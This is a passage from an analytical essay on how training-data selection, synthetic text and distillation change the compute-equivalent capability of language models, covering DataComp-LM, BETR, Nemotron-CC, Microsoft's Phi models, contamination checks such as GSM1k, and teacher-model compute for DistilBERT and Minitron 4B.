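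In *DataComp-LM*, Li and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens. It scored 63.7% on MMLU, compared with 66.2% for Llama 3 8B, and averaged 57.1 across 22 tests, compared with 57.6. They report that Llama 3 8B took 6.6 times as much compute. The 6ND rule gives about the same ratio, with 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP for their model and 7.2 × 10²³ for Llama 3 8B.

But this was not a controlled comparison, and much of the 6.6-fold difference is unrelated to the text. Meta overtrained Llama 3 8B far more heavily than Li and colleagues overtrained their model, which used about 370 tokens per parameter. Under the corrected loss formula, a well-split model would need 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to match the predicted loss of Llama 3 8B and about 5 × 10²² to match that of the *DataComp-LM* model, a ratio of 2.6. Meta's heavier overtraining therefore accounts for a factor of about 2.5,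 and the text and methods together account for at most about 2.6. Li and colleagues also added code and mathematics to their filtered web text, and used 30% mathematics in the final phase of training.

A more recent experiment applies the same idea to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) comes from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation and so has an interest in the result. The company trained pairs of models with the same design, settings and compute on 25 billion tokens each, one on a public dataset and the other on DatologyAI's improved version of it. At 2 billion parameters, the improved data raised the average score on 20 tests by 11.7 points.

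On the 11 tests whose formats had influenced the choice of data, the gain was 15.4 points. Much of that gain came from tests of locating objects in an image, and without them it was 4.8 points. The other nine tests all improved, with a gain of 7.2 points. The improved data also includes model-written examples, and both models started from a language model and an image encoder that other developers had already trained. The experiment is therefore good evidence that data can matter a lot at fixed compute, but it doesn't give a figure that applies to pre-training a language model.

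### Choosing text that resembles the tests

Every filter favours some abilities over others, even if its designers never choose them. Li and colleagues, for example, tried several kinds of example text and kept the kind that led to the best test scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* makes the choice explicit, with a method called benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR:

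1. Take questions from ten standard tests, leaving out the questions that will be used for scoring, and a sample of 10 million web documents.
2. Turn each question and document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content.
3. For each question, rank the documents by similarity. A document's score is its best rank for any question, so it only has to be very close to one of them.
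4. Train a fast classifier to recognise the top 10% of the sample, apply it to the whole collection and keep the best 10% of the tokens.

To measure the effect, the BETR team trained more than 500 models with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters, 53 for each dataset. Because training losses on different texts aren't comparable, they measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to test questions. For each dataset and test, they fitted DeepMind's formula to these results, then fitted an S-shaped curve to convert them to accuracy. From these fits, they calculated how much compute a well-split model would need to reach a given accuracy with each dataset. The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the compute needed with one dataset to that needed with another, averaged over the accuracies that both can reach.

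These are the gains over the same web text without a classifier:

| Test | DCLM-Baseline | BETR, aimed at these ten tests | BETR, aimed at 39 other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, easy questions | 10.2 | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| ARC, hard questions | 8.7 | 13.8 | 10.2 |
| MMLU | 5.7 | 5.7 | 7.9 |
| SciQ | 3.2 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| LAMBADA | 1.9 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| TriviaQA | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Winogrande | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
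| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| PIQA | 1.0 | 9.7 | 0.5 |
| From the average score | 2.6 | 4.7 | 3.1 |

On average, BETR aimed at the ten tests gives 1.8 times the gain of DCLM-Baseline. On a second collection, the full Nemotron-CC, it gives 2.5 times the gain, and the paper's summary combines the two figures as 2.1. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the result. Removing overlaps with the test questions changed the average score by only 0.2 points. When Li and colleagues removed MMLU questions from DCLM-Baseline, the MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%.

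In the same experiments, the best ratio of tokens to parameters was about 10 to 12, compared with DeepMind's 20. It showed no clear trend as compute grew and hardly differed between filtered and unfiltered text. So better selection does not explain the lower ratio, and the result counts against DeepSeek's suggestion that text quality changes the best ratio. Training at a ratio this far from the best one wastes very little compute.

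### Converting a score gap into compute

A gap between two scores becomes easier to interpret if you can express it as a compute-equivalent gain. That requires at least one more result, which shows how quickly the score rises with compute on the same text. The BETR team provide one, because they also trained their 7-billion-parameter models on ten times as many tokens. These are averages over the ten tests:

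| Text | Training tokens | Average of ten tests | Average without MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 140 billion | 56.0 | 59.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 140 billion | 61.0 | 61.9 |
| No classifier | 1.4 trillion | 63.3 | 64.2 |

The calculation goes like this:

1. At 140 billion tokens, the classifier adds 61.0 − 56.0 = 5.0 points.
2. Ten times more compute, without the classifier, adds 63.3 − 56.0 = 7.3 points.
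3. If the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles, 5.0 points correspond to 5.0/7.3 = 0.68 of a tenfold increase. The gain is 10^0.68, or about 4.8.
4. MMLU accounts for half of the gap in step 1. Without it, the classifier adds 2.7 points and the tenfold increase adds 5.0, so the gain is 10^0.54, or about 3.5.
5. This assumes that the developer spends all the extra compute on tokens, which takes the model from about 20 to about 70 tokens per parameter. A well-split model would need less. According to the corrected loss formula, the gain is then about 3.0.

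The BETR team's own figure, based on many more models and a wide range of budgets, is 2.6. The rough answer in step 3 was almost twice as high.

MMLU is hard to use here because scores jump once a model learns to choose among lettered options, and small differences in training can change when that happens. Li and colleagues and the BETR team each trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, but the first scored 38.3% on MMLU and the second 52.8%. For its fits, the BETR team removed the letters and compared the probabilities of the text of each answer, which gives a smoother curve.

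### Tasks that gain little or lose

A compute-equivalent gain for selected text applies only to the tests used to measure it. DCLM-Baseline has a gain of 10 on easy science questions but provides no benefit on physical common sense (PIQA). When BETR selects text for other tests, its gain on PIQA is 0.5, so a developer would need twice as much compute to match a model trained on unfiltered text. The BETR paper suggests that selection helps most with knowledge found in particular documents, such as scientific facts, and least with abilities that a model learns from all kinds of text.

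Choosing training text to resemble one test can raise a model's score on that test and lower its score on another. A model trained on text chosen to resemble HellaSwag scored 61.5% on HellaSwag and 28.7% on MMLU, compared with 56.1% on HellaSwag for a model trained on unfiltered text. A model trained on text chosen to resemble MMLU scored 53.0% on MMLU but only 50.8% on HellaSwag.

Choosing training text to match a set of tests can raise a model's scores on those tests without raising its scores on others, even when the set is as broad as ten tests. The BETR paper reports results on 39 other tests for its 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The model trained on text chosen to match the original ten averaged 44.2, the same as the model trained on unfiltered text, while the model trained on DCLM-Baseline averaged 46.3. Someone who saw only the original ten tests would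 have ranked the model trained on the matched text highest and overestimated its general capability.

FineWeb-Edu has a similar bias. Penedo and colleagues found that training on it made models better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code, but worse at predicting ordinary web pages and posts from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Developers rarely test how well models handle informal writing, so a model can get worse at it without scoring lower on the usual benchmarks.

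When selected training text raises a model's MMLU score, the model is better at answering such questions. But the higher score is weak evidence of how well the model does tasks that the selected text doesn't resemble.

### Larger budgets and looser filters

A strict filter also becomes harder to use as the training run grows. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline discard about 90% of the text, and Su and colleagues report that most of what remains is near-copies. By their count, 1 trillion of DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens are unique, as are 0.2 trillion of FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion. They cite earlier research that found diminishing returns after about four passes through the same text.

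Goyal and colleagues studied this problem in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), using CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. According to the BETR team, larger models did better with looser filters when limited data had to be repeated during training.

The BETR team found the same pattern in language models that never repeated their text. On Nemotron-CC, keeping the top 3% of tokens worked best below about 10²¹ FLOP and the top 10% worked best around 10²² FLOP. Beyond 10²³ FLOP, their fitted curves favour the top 30%. They summarise the best percentage to keep as:

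F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

Their explanation is that small models need carefully chosen text, while larger ones can also learn from noisier but more varied text. *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data* (Chang, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2024) provides some further evidence for this. Its measure of text quality mattered more for models with 25 to 500 million parameters than for a model with 1.5 billion, though all of these models are very small and were trained on the same text many times.

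We can't use the formula to determine how strictly frontier developers should filter their data. Taken literally, it implies that no filtering is best at 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the training compute of Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. On the other collection, the exponent was 0.14, which implies keeping about 23% of the data at the same compute. Both results are extrapolated to more than 6,000 times the compute of the largest runs in the fits. For a model of fixed size, the best filter loosens much more slowly as compute grows. With 6.6 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the BETR team's fit implies keeping about 13%. But the top 10% of Nemotron-CC is 630 billion tokens, so a developer would have to repeat it 24 times to reach 15 trillion.

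A filter's benefit can also shrink with longer training. For the 7-billion-parameter models, DCLM-Baseline's lead over unfiltered text, excluding MMLU, was 2.7 points at 140 billion tokens and 0.8 at 1.4 trillion. The lead may have shrunk partly because high scores are harder to improve. Still, the gain measured in a short experiment is probably larger than the same filter would give in a long training run.

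Su and colleagues built Nemotron-CC for such long runs. They found that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers each recognised only about 10% of the high-quality text, so they combined three classifiers and kept each document's highest score. They also stopped applying the usual filtering rules to high-scoring documents, because those rules removed 18% of the high-quality tokens. The full dataset has 4.4 trillion unique tokens from the web, plus 1.9 trillion that a model rewrote. A model trained on it matches one trained on DCLM-Baseline on MMLU.

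Su and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from this dataset. Llama 3.1 8B has the same size and number of training tokens, so the two models took about the same compute. Their model scored 70.3% on MMLU, compared with 65.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, but the two models' averages over ten tests were 64.7% and 64.2%.

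## Judging small models trained on synthetic text: the Phi series

Nemotron-CC included some web text that a model had rewritten. Microsoft's Phi models rely much more on synthetic text, which is training text written or rewritten by another model. These models are small, but on many exams they match models trained with several times as much compute.

The table lists the main releases up to the end of 2024, with compute calculated as 6ND. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems, each describing a Python function for the model to write.

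| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 51 billion | 39 | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | – | 50.6 |
| phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 150 billion | 115 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 37.6 | 34.1 |
| phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 1.4 trillion | 519 | 2.3 × 10²² | 56.7 | 59.0 |
| phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 868 | 7.5 × 10²² | 68.8 | 58.5 |
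| phi-3-small | 7 billion | 4.8 trillion | 686 | 2.0 × 10²³ | 75.7 | 61.0 |
| phi-3-medium | 14 billion | 4.8 trillion | 343 | 4.0 × 10²³ | 78.0 | 62.2 |
| phi-4 | 14 billion | 9.8 trillion | 700 | 8.2 × 10²³ | 84.8 | 82.6 |

Small differences between rows mean little, because Microsoft changed how it ran the tests. *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) gives phi-3-medium a score of 62.2% on HumanEval, but the model scored 67.8% when retested for *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024). Phi-3 and phi-4 had also been instruction-tuned before they were tested, unlike phi-1.5 and phi-2.

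The hardware figures roughly confirm the compute estimates. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), phi-4 took 21 days on 1,920 H100 chips. To perform 8.2 × 10²³ operations in that time, each chip had to run at about 24% of its peak speed. Phi-2 took 14 days on 96 A100 chips, which implies about 63%. Training runs usually reach 30% to 50%, so the 6ND estimates are probably right to within a factor of about two.

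Phi-2 was trained with about a seventh of the compute used for Llama 2 13B and scored slightly higher on MMLU (56.7% against 54.8%). The corrected loss formula predicts a loss of 2.15 for phi-2, worse than the 2.09 it predicts for the first LLaMA 7B, which scored only 35.1% on MMLU. When Microsoft ran the same tests on phi-3-mini and the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, phi-3-mini scored 68.8% on MMLU and Llama 3 8B, trained with almost ten times the compute, scored 66.5%.

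Phi-4 and Llama 3 8B are a pair with similar compute and very different results. Phi-4 took about 14% more compute and scored 84.8% on MMLU, compared with the 69.4% that Meta reports for Llama 3 8B. Phi-4 has a less extreme split, which explains part of the gap. By the formula, a well-split model would need 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP to match phi-4's predicted loss and 1.3 × 10²³ to match Llama 3 8B's. The rest has to come from the text, the post-training and other methods. (None of these figures include the compute of the models that wrote the synthetic text.)

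### How Microsoft made the text

For phi-1, a model that writes Python code, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, describe three datasets:

1. Filtered code. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 files for their educational value to someone learning to program. A classifier trained on these ratings then selected about 6 billion tokens from a collection of over 35 billion.
2. Textbooks. GPT-3.5 wrote just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks, in which explanations alternate with code.
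3. Exercises. GPT-3.5 wrote about 880,000 exercises with solutions, or 180 million tokens. Each one describes a function and then gives the code for it.

Microsoft trained phi-1 on the first two datasets for about eight passes and then fine-tuned it on the exercises.

A model given the same request many times tends to write the same few things with small changes. To avoid this, Gunasekar and colleagues varied the topic and intended reader of each textbook, and the name of the function in each exercise. They took the idea from TinyStories, an earlier set of synthetic children's stories, where each request listed random words the story had to include.

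Phi-1.5 extended the method to common sense and general knowledge. Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, chose 20,000 topics, included samples of web text in the prompts for variety, and generated about 20 billion tokens. They combined these with phi-1's data into a training set of about 30 billion tokens and trained the model on it for five passes. For phi-2, Microsoft added selected web pages to the training data. It also built phi-2 partly from phi-1.5, by a method that Microsoft Research's *Phi-2* describes only as embedding the smaller model's knowledge in the larger one.

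The process had become much more elaborate by phi-4. Abdin and colleagues describe 50 types of synthetic dataset with about 400 billion tokens in total. Most started from seeds, which are passages or questions that people wrote. The seeds had to be clean, because even minor errors badly damaged the text that models derived from them.

Microsoft collected questions from websites and had a model answer each one several times. It dropped questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or unclear if the answers were entirely inconsistent. For the rest, it used the most common answer as the reference. In other datasets, a model criticised and revised its own drafts. For some programming data, a model read existing code and wrote an instruction that could have led to it. Microsoft kept each pair of instruction and code only if code regenerated from the instruction closely matched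 the original.

Phi-4's pre-training text had this composition:

| Source | Share of training tokens | Unique tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Other synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Code (partly synthetic) | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Academic papers, books and other acquired text | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

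Phi-4 was trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, but only about 3.3 trillion of them were unique. Someone who knew only the total token count, D, might assume the model had seen three times as much material as it did.

### Why synthetic text might teach more per token

Gunasekar and colleagues looked at random samples of ordinary code and found much of it useless for learning to program. Many files depend on other files that the model isn't given. Others only define constants or set up buttons, and the interesting steps are often buried in long, badly documented functions. A textbook, by contrast, explains one idea at a time and contains everything the reader needs to follow it.

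Abdin and colleagues give two further reasons, the first of which is the order of the text. A person who writes up a mathematics problem may put the answer at the top, even though they found it last. A language model then has to predict that answer before seeing any of the working, which is nearly impossible and teaches it little. When a model writes the solution, it produces each token from the ones before it, so another model can follow the steps more easily.

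The second reason concerns style. If a fact appears only in forum posts, a model learns to associate it with forum posts and may not produce it in a chat. Rewriting the fact as a chat reply makes it easier for the model to use there. This should raise scores on questions posed in the same style as the training text even if the model reasons no better, so it is important to test Phi models on other kinds of task.

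### Synthetic text against filtered web text

Microsoft reports several experiments that separate the effect of synthetic text from that of filtering. A 350-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered code stopped improving at 12.2% on HumanEval, after about 200 billion tokens. Training on filtered code raised the score to 17.7% after about 75 billion tokens, and adding the textbooks raised it to 20.1%. Fine-tuning on the exercises then raised it to 45%. The same fine-tuning raised the full-sized phi-1 from 29% to 50.6%. It took seven hours, compared with almost four days for pre-training. Most of the gain therefore came from a small dataset in the same format as the test.

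For phi-1.5, Li, Bubeck and colleagues trained two variants of the same size, one on filtered web text and code alone and one on a mixture of web and synthetic text:

| Test (%) | Web only | Synthetic (phi-1.5) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 47.8 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| PIQA | 74.3 | 76.6 | 77.0 |
| MMLU | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| ARC, hard questions | 32.9 | 44.4 | 44.9 |
| Winogrande | 60.4 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
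| HumanEval | 17.2 | 34.1 | 41.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | under 3 | 40.2 | 44.6 |

The synthetic text made no difference on HellaSwag but a very large difference in mathematics, where phi-1.5 solved the problems by writing short programs. The variant trained on both web and synthetic text used twice as much compute as phi-1.5, so its small lead on most tests isn't clear evidence that web text helps.

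For phi-4, Abdin and colleagues trained 13-billion-parameter models without any ordinary web text and compared them with phi-3-medium, which had seen both kinds. The differences, in percentage points, were:

| Training text | MMLU | MATH (competition problems) | HumanEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | +0.8 | +4.9 | +12.1 | −14.8 |
| Half synthetic, half rewritten web pages | +0.3 | +8.1 | +13.3 | −7.7 |

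The synthetic text was newer than phi-3's and included new sources, so its advantage in mathematics and code does not come entirely from using synthetic text instead of web pages. But the drop in TriviaQA score is large, and rewriting web pages recovered only half of it.

Another set of experiments used 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1 trillion tokens each. Compared with phi-4's final mixture, using only synthetic text for the variable part of the mixture raised MMLU by 3.3 points and lowered TriviaQA by 3.0. Combining synthetic text with web pages, without rewrites, raised TriviaQA by 6.9 and left the average over eight tests unchanged. Microsoft knowingly chose a mixture with a slightly lower average than the best one to keep more factual knowledge.

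### Phi-1 on unfamiliar problems

When a 1.3-billion-parameter model scores 50.6% on HumanEval, readers may suspect contamination, meaning that its training data included the test problems or close copies of them. The exercises were the obvious place to look, so Gunasekar and colleagues first searched them for 13-word sequences that also occur in HumanEval. They found four matches, all chance similarities in wording.

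That search can't find a reworded problem, so they tried a stronger check. They measured how similar each exercise was to each test problem in meaning and in the structure of the code, ignoring names and comments. They removed the similar exercises, retrained phi-1 and compared it with StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters. With their strictest setting, which removed 354,000 of the 880,000 exercises, the scores were:

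| HumanEval problems | Number | phi-1 | phi-1, retrained | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a similar exercise in the original data | 116 | 59.5% | 52.6% | 45.7% |
| Without one | 48 | 29.2% | 27.1% | 31.2% |
| All | 164 | 50.6% | 45.1% | 41.5% |

Gunasekar and colleagues conclude that contamination does not explain phi-1's performance, because the retrained model still beats StarCoder overall. That is good evidence that copied problems don't explain the result, but phi-1's whole lead comes from problems similar to its exercises. On the other 48 problems, phi-1 solved 14 and StarCoder solved 15.

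A second check gave a similar result. A separate team, with no access to the exercises, wrote 50 deliberately unusual problems, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. Gunasekar and colleagues call phi-1's score significantly higher, but a one-point difference on 50 problems is negligible. On HumanEval, phi-1 led StarCoder by 17 points.

Phi-1's tie with StarCoder is still remarkable, because StarCoder was trained on 1 trillion tokens, using more than 200 times as much compute. Specialisation explains part of the result, since phi-1 was trained only on Python and StarCoder on many other programming languages as well. Phi-1 also performs poorly when requests contain grammatical mistakes or involve less common software libraries. For short, clearly described Python functions, phi-1 keeps its compute advantage on new problems, but not its lead in accuracy over much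 larger models.

### GSM1k: fresh school arithmetic

The best outside check on the later models is a test by the company Scale AI. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. People wrote all of them without help from language models. Other annotators solved each problem independently, and the team discarded any problem whose answers differed.

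A drop in scores shows something about a model only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. They also offered annotators a reward for picking out the one new problem among five, and the annotators succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In another trial, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.4 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier.

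Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on the original ones. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems in almost every version and size, with Phi-2 scoring 6% lower. The leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets.

But phi-2 still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which took 37 times as much compute. A 6% drop therefore removes only a small part of phi-2's advantage for its compute. Microsoft Research says that phi-2 beats Llama 2 70B at both mathematics and code, but in its own figures phi-2 trails in mathematics (61.1% to 64.1%) and leads only in code (53.7% to 38.3%).

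Zhang and colleagues doubt that leaked questions fully explain the drops. A model trained on a test's questions should assign their text a high probability. Across the models, that probability was only loosely related to the size of the drop, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected training data similar to the benchmark, or chose the version of the model that scored best on it. The first explanation fits Phi well, since Microsoft deliberately trains it on many exam-like questions with worked solutions.

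GSM1k is limited for the same reason. It can show that a model memorised GSM8K answers, but its problems are of the same kind. A model trained to be good at short arithmetic word problems will do well on both, whatever its ability at other tasks.

### Phi-4 on new exams

Microsoft made its contamination checks stricter for phi-4. Abdin and colleagues compared the training text with 20 benchmarks and removed any document that shared a sequence of 13 words with a test question, apart from common phrases. They also removed documents with a large share of matching seven-word sequences. In one example, the filter caught a problem about oarsmen that uses the same weights as a test question but asks for a different quantity. Abdin and colleagues concede that the method can miss rephrased questions. This is a particular weakness for synthetic text, because much of it is rephrased material.

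The stronger reply is a new exam. In November 2024, 78 new questions became available from the four papers of the AMC 10 and AMC 12, American mathematics competitions for school students. Microsoft had already collected all of phi-4's training data. Its three final candidate models each averaged more than 89 points out of 150, and phi-4 outscored much larger models, including some leading ones. (Microsoft chose among the candidates after seeing the scores of the other two but before testing the one it released, which leaves little room for selection.)

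This is convincing evidence that phi-4's skill at competition mathematics is real. Wider tests give a more mixed picture. These are scores that Abdin and colleagues report, in per cent:

| Test | What it asks for | phi-4 | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | graduate-level science questions | 56.1 | 42.9 | 49.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH | competition problems | 80.4 | 75.6 | 66.3 | 74.6 |
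| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 84.8 | 79.9 | 86.3 | 88.1 |
| PhiBench | original questions written at Microsoft | 56.2 | 49.8 | 57.1 | 72.4 |
| LiveBench | varied tasks with regularly replaced questions | 47.6 | 46.6 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| DROP | reading a passage and calculating from it | 75.5 | 85.5 | 90.2 | 80.9 |
| IFEval | following exact instructions | 63.0 | 78.7 | 89.3 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA | obscure facts | 3.0 | 5.4 | 20.9 | 39.4 |

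(Llama's score on MATH is probably too low, because the test software demanded a strict answer format. Meta reports 77%.)

Phi-4 beats GPT-4o on GPQA and MATH, although GPT-4o generated some of its training data. Abdin and colleagues take this as evidence that phi-4 goes beyond distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. But after the first stage of post-training, phi-4 scored 47.3% on GPQA, below GPT-4o. It overtook GPT-4o during two further rounds that trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones. So at least its lead on GPQA can't be credited to the pre-training text alone.

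Phi-4 scores 16 points below GPT-4o on PhiBench. Microsoft used that benchmark to choose phi-4's data and settings, so the score is more likely to overstate the model's ability than to understate it. Phi-4 leads Qwen 2.5 14B, a model of the same size, by 13 points on GPQA but by only one point on LiveBench. Its advantage on science questions and mathematics is much larger than its advantage on varied, unfamiliar tasks. An estimate of its general capability based on MMLU or GPQA would be too high.

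### Factual recall

The Phi models are consistently weak at recalling facts, and they tend to be weaker when a larger share of their training text is synthetic. In Microsoft's tests, Phi-3-medium beat Mistral 7B by 16 points on MMLU, but Mistral, with half the parameters, was slightly ahead on TriviaQA (75.2% to 73.9%).

A small model can store only so many facts, so Microsoft deliberately omitted some from Phi-3's training data to leave more of the model's capacity for reasoning. *Phi-3 Technical Report* gives the result of a particular football match as an example of text worth removing. The developers call their aim a "data optimal" regime, in which the text suits the size of the model. Scores on several tests improved much less from 7 to 14 billion parameters than from 3.8 to 7 billion, and the developers suspected that their data mixture didn't suit the larger model as well.

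Phi-4 scored 3.0% on SimpleQA, a benchmark that gives little credit for declining to answer. Before post-training, the model almost never declined a question it couldn't answer. If asked who the 297th-ranked tennis player was, it would give a plausible but made-up name. Microsoft then trained it to decline questions that it usually got wrong. In Abdin and colleagues' example, a model that gets 6% right and 94% wrong scores 6%, while one that gets 3% right, 3% wrong and declines the rest scores 5.6%, even though most users would prefer the second.

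That defence is fair for the comparison with Qwen 2.5 14B, which phi-4 beat on this test before post-training. It doesn't explain the gap to Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 20.9%. Abdin and colleagues themselves estimate that small models such as phi-4 can answer only 5% to 10% of these questions.

Microsoft suggests connecting the models to a search engine. That would help, but phi-4 is also below average at using retrieved documents. When answering questions from retrieved Wikipedia articles, it scored 58.1%, compared with 62.2% for Qwen 2.5 14B and 65.3% for Llama 3.3 70B.

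### Exam scores and everyday use

Phi-4's 63% on IFEval reflects its frequent failure to keep to an exact format, such as a table or a fixed number of bullet points. Its developers acknowledge this weakness and attribute it to training text that concentrated on questions and reasoning. They expect that more synthetic text on following instructions would fix it. They also say that the model gives long answers to simple questions because it was trained on so many worked solutions, and that they tuned it for single questions instead of conversations.

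A model's chat-quality score can rise while its instruction following gets worse. On ArenaHard, where a GPT-4 model judges the replies, phi-4 rose from 56.7% to 75.4% during post-training and almost matched GPT-4o. But Microsoft had used GPT-4o as the judge when it trained phi-4 to prefer better replies, and Abdin and colleagues note that this training was particularly useful for ArenaHard for that reason. Over the same period, phi-4's score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 66.2% to 63.0%.

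Anyone estimating a Phi-like model's capability from its training compute should therefore correct the estimate separately for each ability. The model will probably do far better than is usual for its compute at mathematics, science questions and short programs, but there is no good reason to expect the same for recalling facts or following detailed instructions.

### Other experiments with synthetic pre-training text

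Microsoft didn't publish the datasets behind the main Phi results, so other researchers have had to test the general idea on their own text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares ordinary web text with two kinds of synthetic text: rephrased web pages and textbook-style passages that a model generated.

Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, but with large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. The best share of rephrased text depended on model size and data, but settled at around 30%. Models with more than about 8 billion parameters didn't necessarily write better training text than models of about that size.

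Models trained only on textbook-style text had a clearly higher loss on many kinds of text, especially with small amounts of data. Training on mixtures that included it also showed signs of model collapse, the deterioration that can occur when models learn from the output of other models. Training on rephrased text showed no such signs at the scales tested.

These results are consistent with phi-1.5's strong performance after training on textbook-style text, because the two teams measured different things. Loss on a broad range of text covers everything that people write about, while HumanEval and GSM8K test a few skills that textbooks teach directly. A model can easily improve on those benchmarks while its loss on broad text gets worse. Phi-4's ablations fit this explanation, because removing web text raised the scores in mathematics and code and sharply lowered the TriviaQA score.

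The value of textbook-style text may also depend on how developers organise it. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) finds that organising synthetic textbook data at the level of whole books makes it more useful for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) turns existing web text into synthetic mathematics data to test whether models keep improving predictably as they train on more of it. Mathematics is also where the Phi models hold up best on new questions, so good results in mathematics would not show that synthetic text can replace web text for other abilities.

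## Counting the compute of teacher models

Phi-4's training compute figure leaves out the compute used by the models that wrote its synthetic text. The figures for many small models are similarly incomplete. Their developers used a larger model, the teacher, to train a smaller one, the student, and the usual 6ND formula counts only the student's training compute.

### What a student gets from its teacher

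One way to use a teacher is to have it write text and then train the student on that text like any other. At each position, the training text contains only the token that the teacher chose. The developer needs only the teacher's output, so this works even with a closed model available only through a paid service.

The other way is distillation on the teacher's output probabilities. Both models process the same text, and the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every token in the vocabulary. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. After "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful", BERT gives high probabilities to "day" and "life", and small ones to words such as "future", "story" and "world". Ordinary training would show the student only the word that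 came next in the original sentence, while the teacher's probabilities also show which other words would have fitted, and how well.

For each token, the distillation loss is:

−Σ tᵢ log sᵢ

Here tᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i, sᵢ is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Ordinary training uses the same formula with t set to 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. The developer needs the teacher's full probabilities, which usually means having a copy of the teacher.

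A student can also inherit some of its teacher's parameters. Sanh and colleagues made DistilBERT by copying every other layer of BERT and then distilling. When they started from random parameters instead, the average score on GLUE, a set of nine language tests, fell by 3.7 points. Leaving out the distillation loss, which trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities, lowered the score by 3.0 points. The copied parameters therefore helped at least as much as the teacher's probabilities.

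### DistilBERT and the 3% figure

DistilBERT has 66 million parameters and BERT has 110 million. Their GLUE scores were 77.0 and 79.5, so DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's score. (ELMo, an older model, scored 68.7, and DistilBERT kept about three quarters of BERT's lead over it.)

Epoch AI uses DistilBERT to show how much compute distillation can save, and puts its training at 3% of the compute used to train BERT. The original paper doesn't support that number. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on 8 V100 chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours. They compare this with RoBERTa, a later and more heavily trained version of BERT, which took 1,024 V100s for a day, or 24,576 chip-hours. DistilBERT therefore used 2.9% as many chip-hours as RoBERTa, but its teacher was BERT, whose training compute the paper doesn't report.

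Whatever the saving was, it was available only to someone who already had BERT. Counting the teacher, DistilBERT took more compute than BERT did.

### An account of Minitron 4B

Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, give enough detail to work out the full account for a more recent model. Their team at Nvidia made Minitron 4B like this:

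1. Start with Nemotron-4 15B, an Nvidia model with 15.6 billion parameters and 8 trillion training tokens.
2. Run 1,024 samples of text through it, rank its internal units by how strongly they respond, and remove the weakest until about 8 billion parameters remain.
3. Train the smaller model on 94 billion tokens to match the original model's probabilities. The result is Minitron 8B.
4. Cut Minitron 8B down to 4.19 billion parameters and train it on 94 billion tokens, again with the 15-billion model as the teacher.

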